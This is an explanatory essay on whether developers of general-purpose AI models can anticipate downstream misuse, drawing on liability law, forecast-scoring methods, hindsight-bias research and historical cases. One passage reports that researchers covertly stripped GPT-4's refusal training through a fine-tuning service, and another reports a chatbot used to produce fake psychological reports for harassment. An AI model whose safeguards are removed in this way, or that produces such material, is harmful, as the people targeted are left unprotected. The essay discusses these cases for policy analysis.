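# Can developers be expected to anticipate downstream uses of general-purpose AI models?

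## What developers are being asked to foresee

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, can perform many different tasks, and can be built into many different products by other people. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The same model can write a children's story, debug a program, draft a contract or discuss a user's divorce. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it, chooses very few of these uses. Some of them harm people, and courts, legislators and the people harmed now ask whether the developer should have foreseen it.

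A downstream use is anything people do with a model after its release, whether helpful or harmful. Misuse is harmful use that the developer did not intend or that it expressly forbade. How much a developer can anticipate matters because nearly every precaution depends on foresight. A company cannot test for a use that nobody there has thought of, or warn the public about it.

### Products with one use and models with thousands

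Most older AI products did one job. A lender that wanted help with credit applications, for example, had a model trained on past applications and their outcomes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call such systems task-specific in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The developer knows the job and often builds the system with the customer, so both can know, or at least foresee, what might go wrong, such as too many errors or a bias against some group of applicants. They can also measure these problems before launch by holding back some past cases from training and checking the model's answers against the actual outcomes.

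A general-purpose model has no specific use when it is first trained. Engineers train a language model, for example, by masking words in enormous quantities of text and having the model fill them in. To do this well for arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which is also useful for tasks it was not trained on. The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems.

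Wang and colleagues conclude that for these models "many ultimate uses will be hard, if not impossible, to foresee". They add that even where a developer can predict the general field of use, the model's complexity probably makes specific outcomes unpredictable. The law has usually been lenient with makers in this position, and does not, for example, hold telephone manufacturers liable for crimes that people arrange by phone.

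This argument is conceptual. Wang and colleagues did not test it by asking developers to list future uses and counting what the lists missed. Their claim also covers only "many" uses, which is well short of all uses or all harmful ones. They think developers are still responsible, because developers can control the systems they release, there are few of them, and everyone downstream depends on them. But these reasons concern control and market power, so a person could accept all of them and still believe that the developer had no idea how the system would be used.

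*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice, draws a similar contrast. According to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, the maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. But the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe such a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and a claimant may find it difficult to show that any particular use was foreseeable when the range of uses is so wide.

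### From developer to user

A model often reaches users through a deployer, a business or individual who builds it into a product or service for others. Users can also reach models directly through the developer's own apps, and one company can have several of these roles. The chain from developer to user can branch very widely. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

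Developers find it hard to foresee how a model will be used because deployers can modify it. A deployer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, usually to improve a particular skill. A deployer can also leave the model unchanged and add scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools such as a search engine or work through a long task in steps. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of such techniques by Davidson and colleagues. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Neither fine-tuning nor scaffolding costs much, and fine-tuning typically cost less than one per cent of the original training. The model people use may therefore be considerably more capable than the one the developer examined before release.

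The model may also have been safer before it was modified. Researchers have cheaply undone the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and one team did this covertly to OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own fine-tuning service. Another team found that even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken the safeguards. This is a problem for anyone who hopes deployers will foresee the risks instead, because in that case the deployer does not know about the change either. Williams and colleagues write that deployers know little about how the developer made the model, and that developers are unlikely to predict the risks of all potential modifications. They also concede that verifiable cases of concrete harm from a modified model are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is so difficult to trace a harm back to the modification.

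How much a developer sees after release depends mostly on where the model runs. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut people off. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, for example, describes revoking access when the company detects users who may be planning violence. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run and alter a copy on their own machines, and the developer loses most of its oversight and control over what they do with it.

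Even a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can choose how much to ask about uses in advance. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company was ruling in February 2021 on kinds of application as narrow as tweet generators, which it did not allow. By October 2022, builders no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their apps at all and relied on monitoring for violations instead. The version in force since November 2026 requires advance approval in some cases, including services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models and uses in national security, intelligence and law enforcement. An app does not need approval merely because it runs on one of the models. OpenAI says it revises the rules because "people are using our systems in new ways every day".

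### Two meanings of "expected"

When people ask whether developers can be expected to anticipate downstream uses, they may be asking whether developers will do so or whether it is reasonable to demand it, and they often switch between the two questions. A forecaster who expects rain is predicting it, while a teacher who expects homework is demanding it, even though she knows some pupils won't do it.

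The claim that developers can be expected to anticipate downstream uses may mean that they will think of the important ones before release. Researchers can test this prediction, for instance by comparing dated warnings with what later happened. The claim may also mean that developers ought to think of these uses and should be held accountable if they don't.

A company can foresee a harm without being legally liable for it. Kitchen knife manufacturers know that some people will use knives to stab others, but the law does not hold the manufacturers liable. The UK taskforce puts developers of general-purpose models in the same position. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a model could do far more serious and widespread damage than misuse of a knife.

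Developers can also be asked to answer for harms they could not predict. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, discusses physical injuries that may be caused by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. He argues that agents are unpredictable because developers chose designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret, and that it would be unfair to let developers use that unpredictability as a defense. The argument applies less clearly to misuse, because developers do not choose the fraudsters or stalkers who use their models. But they do choose to build models that can do almost anything and to offer them to almost anyone, and one could extend Abungu's reasoning to that choice.

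Fairness links the two meanings. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives the usual rationale for tying liability to foresight: the law is meant to make people take steps against harms they can foresee, without punishing them for harms they could not possibly have foreseen. Evidence about what developers can predict therefore limits what anyone can reasonably demand of them. But the limit is what they could have foreseen with proper effort, so a developer is not excused for foreseeable harms just because it never looked for them.

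### Category, pathway and event

A demand that developers foresee harm is vague unless it specifies how precisely they must describe the harm beforehand. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 shows why this matters. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, who was in a mental-health crisis, used GPT-4o to produce dozens of psychological reports about her. The reports allegedly looked clinical, with scoring tables and an invented citation style, and he sent such material to people she knew. These allegations are unproven, and Doe has not seen the man's chat logs; her lawyers worked from what he sent her and from emails on which he had copied her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the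 relevant accounts.

One can describe this harm at several levels of detail. The broadest is the category, harassment. The pathway, or how the harm comes about, is more specific. Here, a man has a chatbot write fake psychological assessments of a former partner and circulates them to humiliate her. The most specific level is the single event, with one victim on one day. On 13 November 2025, Doe wrote to OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend had sent her family, friends and managers a report that scored her 31.2 out of 120.

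Developers can be expected to anticipate categories of downstream use. Doe's lawyers point out that OpenAI's usage policies already banned harassment, so the company had foreseen it.

The pathway to the harm is harder to foresee. Its elements were familiar, since people do stalk former partners and a chatbot can write fluently in any professional style. According to the complaint, OpenAI's policies even prohibited evaluating individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "social scoring", although that wording suggests governments and employers more than an angry ex-boyfriend. Someone at OpenAI could have described this pathway before release, but they could also have described many others that sounded just as likely and never happened, and it is far easier to pick out the right one afterwards.

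No developer could have predicted the specific event when it released the model, and it would be unreasonable to expect that. Doe's complaint is still most pointed about the event, because by then OpenAI did not need to predict anything. She alleges that its automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day. When she wrote in November, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then, by her account, did nothing more. A developer learns of a danger this way only if it is in a position to receive the warnings. If the man had been running a model with published weights on his own computer, there would have been no account to flag or close.

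The level matters because each one makes a different precaution possible. A developer that has thought only of "harassment" can write a rule against it and train the model to refuse the obvious cases. One that has thought of the pathway can build a safeguard to match. Doe asks for an order requiring such a safeguard, which would stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. A developer that knows of the event can suspend a particular man and warn a particular woman. A developer can therefore truthfully say it foresaw a harm even though it had nothing in place that would have prevented it. Critics can mislead too, by describing the harm so broadly ("somebody will use this to hurt somebody") that no developer could fail to foresee it.

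### Negligence and strict liability

Most of the legal argument about this concerns tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them, usually for money, without needing a contract between them. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan describes tort law as society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury, and expects it to be the main one for AI as long as there is little regulation before release. Some tort claims require proof of fault. In negligence, the most common of these, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities and, in several forms, to defective products.

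*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that even strict liability presupposes some foresight, because its justification is that someone has created a source of danger that is likely to cause harm and that they can control. On this view, they need to foresee only the general kind of harm. A firm that blasts rock, for example, knows that blasting injures people, even if it cannot say whom or when.

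Doe pleads both negligence and strict liability. Her negligence claims depend largely on what OpenAI knew or should have known about the man, and her strict liability claims on whether GPT-4o was a defective product, regardless of how carefully it was made. In negligence cases, Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events, which will nearly always seem remote or novel if told in enough detail. Legal doctrine governs how judges choose between the two descriptions, and a plaintiff who wins on that point can still lose the case. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that a class of failures may be foreseeable even when a particular failure is not, but holds that this only helps to establish that some duty of care exists. A court would still have to divide the fault among everyone whose conduct, together with the model's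 output, led to the injury.

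## How foresight can be scored

Measuring how well a developer anticipated misuse of its model requires comparing its predictions with what people later did. Meteorologists have long checked weather forecasts this way, and most of their methods apply here. The useful measures are coverage, precision, lead time and calibration.

### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of actual harms that someone had predicted, and precision is the share of predicted harms that occurred. Meteorologists call these the probability of detection and the success ratio. An online guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates both with an invented year of rain forecasts. It rained on 105 days, and the forecasters had predicted rain on 82 of them, so coverage was 78 per cent. They had predicted rain on 120 days in all, so precision was 68 per cent.

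Neither coverage nor precision means much alone. A forecaster who predicts rain every day has perfect coverage but is wrong on every dry day. One who predicts rain only once a year, in the middle of the monsoon, probably has perfect precision but misses all the other rainy days.

Suppose a developer lists 20 categories of misuse before it releases a model. In the following year, 50 incidents become known, and they fall into 12 categories. Nine of the 12 were on the list, and those nine account for 44 of the incidents. The developer's coverage is 75 per cent by category (9 of 12) and 88 per cent by incident (44 of 50). Its precision is 45 per cent (9 of 20).

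The figure by incident is higher because the most common misuses are usually the easiest to anticipate. It also gives every incident the same weight. If the 44 anticipated incidents were mostly spam and one of the other six killed somebody, 88 per cent would greatly overstate the developer's foresight.

The precision of 45 per cent is not as bad as it looks. Some of the 11 categories that did not occur may turn up in the second year, so a prediction needs a deadline before anyone can count it as wrong. False alarms may also be worth having. The working group accepts that forecasters may deliberately overpredict a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when missing it would have serious consequences. Similarly, a developer that lists help with biological weapons presumably hopes this use never occurs.

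If the developer also described pathways, and only 15 of the 50 incidents followed one of them, coverage would be 30 per cent by pathway, compared with 88 per cent by category, for the same model and incidents. If all 15 belonged to listed categories, the developer foresaw only the category of 29 others, which is enough for writing a rule but seldom for designing a safeguard.

Broad lists therefore score well but give little guidance. If the developer had replaced its 20 categories with the single entry "crime and other harmful conduct", its coverage and precision would both have been 100 per cent. Reading coverage alongside false alarms, as meteorologists do to guard against padded forecasts, doesn't solve this problem because merging categories improves both figures. The working group's example of an accurate forecast with little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. One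 partial remedy is to measure skill, which means accuracy relative to a simple alternative. A developer's list ought at least to score better than one copied from the headings of a criminal code.

Very strict matching has the opposite fault, because it can give a useful forecast a low score. The working group describes a forecast of isolated thunderstorms that gets the region right and the exact spots wrong. It scores badly by most standard measures, yet it may be very useful to someone preparing a public forecast. Likewise, a developer might predict that fraudsters will clone the voices of grandchildren, but the fraudsters might clone those of company directors instead. A sensible test is whether the same precaution would have worked against both.

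### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a dated warning and the first documented harm of the kind it describes. A warning published the day before the first incident counts fully towards coverage but leaves little time to act. The lead time needed depends on the precaution. A company can change its usage policy in an afternoon, but retraining a model takes much longer.

It is easy to get a long lead time with a vague warning. Anyone who wrote decades ago that criminals would use computers to deceive people could claim a long lead on every AI scam. Lead time can also be measured only for harms that someone predicted and that then occurred, so an average leaves out the harms nobody predicted. And because lead time runs until someone documents the harm, slow reporting makes the warning look earlier than it was.

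### Calibration and the Brier score

A developer that lists possible uses of its model can convey more by giving each one a probability, which distinguishes near-certainties from remote possibilities. Its forecasts are well calibrated if the things it calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts that were not well calibrated. When the stated chance of rain was 80 per cent or more, it rained only about half the time.

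Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a single score for such forecasts. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

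In the invented example, 9 of the 20 listed categories occurred. A developer that declared all 20 certain would score 0.55. One that gave each a probability of 45 per cent would score about 0.25. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which misuse to work on first. A better-informed developer might have given 80 per cent to ten categories, of which eight occurred, and 10 per cent to the other ten, of which one did. Its forecasts would be just as well calibrated, but it would score 0.125 because it also separated the likely harms from the unlikely ones.

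The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, fools only himself. Suppose a developer believes the chance of some misuse is q but states p. It should then expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The developer can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

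Rain forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of misuse because the forecaster knows beforehand that it will either rain or not. The developer gave no probability to the three categories missing from its list, so the Brier score does not count them. Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. After a year without a catastrophe, a developer that had put the chance at 1 per cent would score slightly worse on that question than one that had put it at zero. It would take a great many such forecasts to show which had the better judgment.

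### Why predictions need dates

All these measures require a record written before the outcome was known. The record must also be complete, because a person who has made 500 predictions can nearly always find one that came true.

People's memories of their predictions are a poor substitute for records made at the time. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) describes a study of predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

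This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff's main experiments tested it on students at two Israeli universities. They read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the episode ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of those groups that sentence was false.

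Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across several episodes. In every one, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than uninformed students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version of the Gurkha experiment, the uninformed group gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while the group that had read of a British victory gave it 57 per cent.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the supposed outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. This task is close to what a court does when it asks what a reasonable developer would have anticipated.

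Students who had read that the British won also gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" than students who weren't told the outcome. In the same way, a sentence on page 40 of a developer's risk assessment can look like the obvious warning after a scandal.

Attempts to replicate these famous experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Other researchers have found the bias in many other settings, so it is probably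 real, but these results don't justify subtracting a standard 11 points from every judgment made in hindsight.

### Judging a precaution after the flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight bias could make a reasonable decision look negligent. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Paying an operator to watch the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. The recording explained that the operator was therefore worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent.

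One group heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24 per cent (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator. A second group heard nearly the same testimony presented as a trial, after the city had decided against hiring one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Although instructed to judge the probability from what the city knew at the time, 58 per cent (15 of 26) found the city liable for not hiring an operator.

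The study was small, and the students decided alone rather than as a jury. A trial may also invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. The estimates clustered around the 10 per cent threshold, so some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it. These limits should not reassure defendants much, because real trials invite blame too.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

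A third group in the flood study heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of other ways events could have gone. These instructions made almost no difference, and 56 per cent (14 of 25) still found the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the studies where this technique had worked, participants had to say or write down why events might have turned out differently, while their own participants only had to think about it.

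Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that such warnings come too late. He gave half of 132 online participants a warning before they read about a case in which someone was harmed. Those who were warned put the likelihood of injury at 41.9 per cent on average, while the others put it at 56.0 per cent. But no group judged the case without knowing the outcome, so the warning may have corrected the bias or may simply have lowered every estimate. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct earlier perspectives might reduce the bias.

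Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tested several ways to reduce hindsight bias, using a story about a farmer who skips flood protection for her workers' lodgings. People who read that the lodgings flooded thought a flood had been likelier, and the farmer more negligent, than people who read that nothing happened. Having participants estimate the probability before they learned the ending reduced the gap only slightly. Showing them both possible endings, and then telling them which was real, left no significant difference in their judgments of probability or negligence. The most effective method was to have an expert state how likely the flood had been beforehand.

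A dated forecast keeps hindsight bias from affecting the score, but the person reading it may still be biased. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a study by Blank and colleagues (2026) of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Researchers who had registered their plans before seeing the data and those who had not found their results equally expected. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is, in which case there may have been little bias to prevent.

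Scoring a developer's list of predictions requires care because the person matching incidents to predictions already knows about the incidents. One precaution is to mix real incidents with equally plausible invented ones and have scorers match them all without knowing which are real. If the list fits the invented incidents as often as the real ones, the developer has shown little foresight.

### Harms missing from the record

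Hindsight makes harms look more foreseeable than they were, and gaps in the record can make a developer's foresight look worse than it was. A developer that forecasts a misuse may prevent it, and the prevented incidents are then missing from the record. Suppose the developer in the invented example used its pathway descriptions to build safeguards that prevented 30 further incidents. Without the safeguards there would have been 80 incidents, 45 of them along pathways it had described, so a developer that wrote the same list and did nothing about it would have scored 56 per cent coverage instead of 30 per cent.

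Prevention also lowers measured precision, since a harm that the developer prevented entirely looks like a false alarm. But a developer could use this to excuse every failed prediction. Records of blocked attempts would support the claim that harm was prevented but would not prove it, because some of the people blocked would never have managed to do any harm, and others will have gone to a different model.

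Unreported harms can make the scores too low or too high. A victim of fraud may be too ashamed to report it, or may never learn that the fraudster used a model. If the harm belongs to a listed category with no other known incidents, the developer's precision looks lower than it should. Coverage may look too high, because people tend to record the harms they already have a name for. If another 50 incidents went unreported and only 10 of them belonged to listed categories, true coverage by incident would be 54 per cent instead of 88.

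Weather forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, which the working group considers acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Evaluators cannot assume that errors in records of misuse are that small. The working group also says that skewed observations can still give a good idea of which of several forecasts is better. Comparing two developers' lists against the same incidents is therefore safer than drawing conclusions from either list's percentage, provided the missing incidents do not favour one list.

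## Earlier technologies whose harmful uses surprised their makers

General-purpose AI models have existed for only a few years. Harmful uses of older technologies have had more time to emerge, and historians and journalists have had more time to find out who foresaw them. Nuclear fission, an Australian experiment on a mouse virus, drug-design software, and Facebook in Myanmar all had actual or possible harmful uses that caught their makers unprepared, for very different reasons.

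### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that there was no prospect of getting useful power from atoms. A cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had shown it was "moonshine" to hope that splitting the atom would release its energy. Rutherford was talking about firing beams of particles at atoms, the method physicists then had. He was right about that, since it used far more energy than it released.

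People foresaw that atomic energy could make an enormously powerful weapon decades before one existed, though nobody could then describe how to build it. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from 1923, repeated the idea that this energy, if anyone could harness it, would be enough "to destroy the world". According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. The historian John Jenkin writes that Rutherford even advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the research.

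Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of one. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so they can easily reach an atom's nucleus. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight, and the process would sustain itself. Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. He applied for patents on the idea in 1934. He wanted it kept secret, so he offered it to the British War Office, which saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted it in 1936.

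Szilard then spent years looking for the element, starting with beryllium, and failed. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty in a letter that it need not keep the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin obtained results showing that uranium splits when neutrons strike it. Szilard heard about this in January and asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter. He also urged other physicists not to publish their neutron results, but a group in Paris published anyway.

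His warning came almost twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima, but it is hard to say how anyone should have acted on it. Governments could have paid for research or watched for progress abroad. Hiding a single patent could not have prevented the discovery, because any of several laboratories could have made it.

### The mousepox experiment

In 2001 a group of Australian scientists published the results of an attempt to control mouse pests with an infectious contraceptive. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, they had genetically altered the mousepox virus in the hope that it would spread among mice and make them infertile. Instead the virus killed the mice, including those with a natural resistance to mousepox and those recently vaccinated against it. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people feared that someone could make a human virus that defeated vaccines too.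 The experiment became the most widely cited example of dual-use biology, meaning research that serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

Later that year, the immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs replied in the *Journal of Virology* under the title "Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted". They argued that earlier studies of related viruses, and of how mice recover from mousepox, already pointed to the result. Both men worked at the same research school in Canberra as Ian Ramshaw, one of the experimenters, so if they were right, the team could have learned of the danger by asking colleagues.

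They wrote after the result was public, though, and hindsight bias may have coloured their judgment. Their reply is an argument from older papers, which is better evidence than simply saying they knew, but it isn't a forecast recorded before the experiment. A fair test would have been to show the plan to immunologists who did not know the result. The reply's claim was also about what the virus would do to mice. Foreseeing that someone might want to use the knowledge as a weapon requires thinking about people as well as viruses.

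A warning before the experiment would have let the team choose a different design or agree in advance what to do with a dangerous result. Afterwards they could only decide whether to publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it could be. Publication would warn other well-meaning researchers, but it could also help a malicious one. No attack based on the published experiment has come to light.

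### The drug designers who were asked about weapons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to propose molecules that might make good medicines. Its software normally gives a lower score to molecules that are likely to be toxic. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organisers invited the company to talk about how people could misuse its kind of AI.

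*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's researchers then set the software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could.

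The company's researchers admit that before the invitation, the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". Even the company's work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed anyone. They had heard about security concerns with germs and dangerous chemicals, but they worked on computers and assumed that these were other people's problems. They add that nobody trains drug designers to think about misuse.

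The conference organisers had foreseen this kind of misuse, and the company worked out a specific way to do it as soon as they asked. Neither would easily have managed this alone, since the arms-control specialists lacked the software and the company had no reason to be suspicious. The warning was also of some practical use, since Urbina and colleagues proposed restricting access to such models and setting up a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be designing poisons. But much of the software and data is freely available, so a single careful company can do little to prevent misuse.

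It isn't clear how much danger Urbina and colleagues had found. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many the world already has. The objection has some merit, because 40,000 more designs will not help would-be poisoners much if they mainly lack the skill and equipment to make a known agent. Urbina and colleagues showed that their software could propose such molecules, but nobody has yet shown that this makes an attack more likely.

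### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2009 fewer than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or internet at home. By 2018 about 20 million used Facebook, and for most of them it was effectively the internet, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of mass violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and some 700,000 of them fled the country. A United Nations investigator said that people had used Facebook to incite the violence.

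Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes the warnings Facebook had received about hate speech in Myanmar. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local technology charity, raised the problem with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. A year later the journalist and academic Aela Callan raised it with Elliot Schrage, a vice-president, at the company's headquarters in California. Emails seen by Reuters for *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) show that Schrage referred her to Facebook's project for bringing the internet to poor countries and to two other officials. Callan said he did not connect her to anyone "who could deal with the actual problem".

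These early warnings were about a general kind of harm, but it soon became clear how that harm could happen. In July 2014 rumours spread on Facebook that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman, and deadly riots followed in Mandalay. Activists tried to alert the company through a private Facebook group they shared with its staff, but nobody answered. When the government blocked Facebook during the riots, Matt Schissler, an academic based in Yangon, contacted the company about the block and got an immediate reply.

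Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015. Over lunch an employee asked him whether the platform could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it was a real possibility. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at the headquarters that Facebook risked becoming what radio had been in the Rwandan genocide, when broadcasters urged people to kill. He repeated the comparison to the company in January 2017, seven months before the army's campaign.

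Much of this timeline rests on what the activists remembered after the outcome was known. Madden's account of the Rwanda comparison, for example, comes from an interview in 2018. But records from the time support the core of the timeline. Al Jazeera published an article on Facebook and hate speech in Myanmar in June 2014, with comment from a company spokesperson, and Reuters reviewed messages from the private group. Facebook did not deny the warnings. Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, attended Madden's talk in 2015 and told Reuters three years later, "We were too slow to respond".

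The obvious precaution was to hire people who could read the posts. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Writing on the company's behalf in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) reported that it had 99 such reviewers by November 2018. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found 13 per cent of the posts it acted against as hate speech before users reported them. In the third quarter of 2018, it found 63 per cent. These figures do not cover the posts it missed, but they show how quickly the company could improve once it tried.

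Preventing a harm can be difficult even when a developer has foreseen it. In 2014 Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by issuing peaceful "flower speech" stickers, which users could post in reply to hateful content. Activists noticed that the stickers were helping hateful posts spread, because the software that decided what people saw counted each sticker as a sign of enjoyment and showed the post to more people.

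BSR consulted about 60 people for its assessment and acknowledged that local groups had been raising concerns since 2012. It also cautioned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses, because protecting human rights is the state's duty. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the result "anodyne", and Amnesty International notes criticism that it ignored the software that promoted hateful posts. Still, BSR's caution matters because the army carried out the campaign. The activists were right that the platform would contribute, but nobody can know how many people the army would have killed or driven out if Facebook had hired 100 Burmese speakers in 2013.

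BSR's own predictions show how uneven foresight can be, even within one document. BSR warned that hate speech and misinformation were likely to get worse around the 2020 elections. But its prediction about the country's political future, that the military might relinquish power or seek to increase it, would have been right whatever happened. The military seized power in February 2021.

### Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences

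The sociologist Robert Merton asked in 1936 why deliberate actions so often have unintended consequences. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists his answers, which include ignorance, error, the "imperious immediacy" of interests, basic values, and public predictions.

Ignorance best explains the failure to foresee fission. In 1933 nobody knew that uranium would split, and Rutherford could not have found out by thinking harder or consulting more people. Merton's idea of ignorance also covers people who could have learned more but had to act with limited time. The mousepox team may have been in this position, if the relevant papers were available.

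Merton often used "error" to mean the assumption that what has worked before will go on working. The drug designers had used computers to improve health for decades without causing harm. Their commitment to medicine may also have played a part, since Merton thought that people who feel bound by their values to do something often don't consider its other consequences.

Merton's "immediacy of interests" means wanting the intended result so much that one doesn't consider other consequences. Madden explained Facebook's lack of interest in 2013 this way, saying the company saw Myanmar as "a tremendous market opportunity". But Merton was explaining why people fail to anticipate consequences, and Facebook's staff were repeatedly told about the danger. From 2015 at the latest, the question is why they did so little about it.

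Merton's last cause is the self-defeating prediction. People hear it and change what they do, so the predicted event does not happen. None of the four histories is an example, and histories of disasters are unlikely to include one, because a prediction of disaster that defeats itself prevents the disaster.

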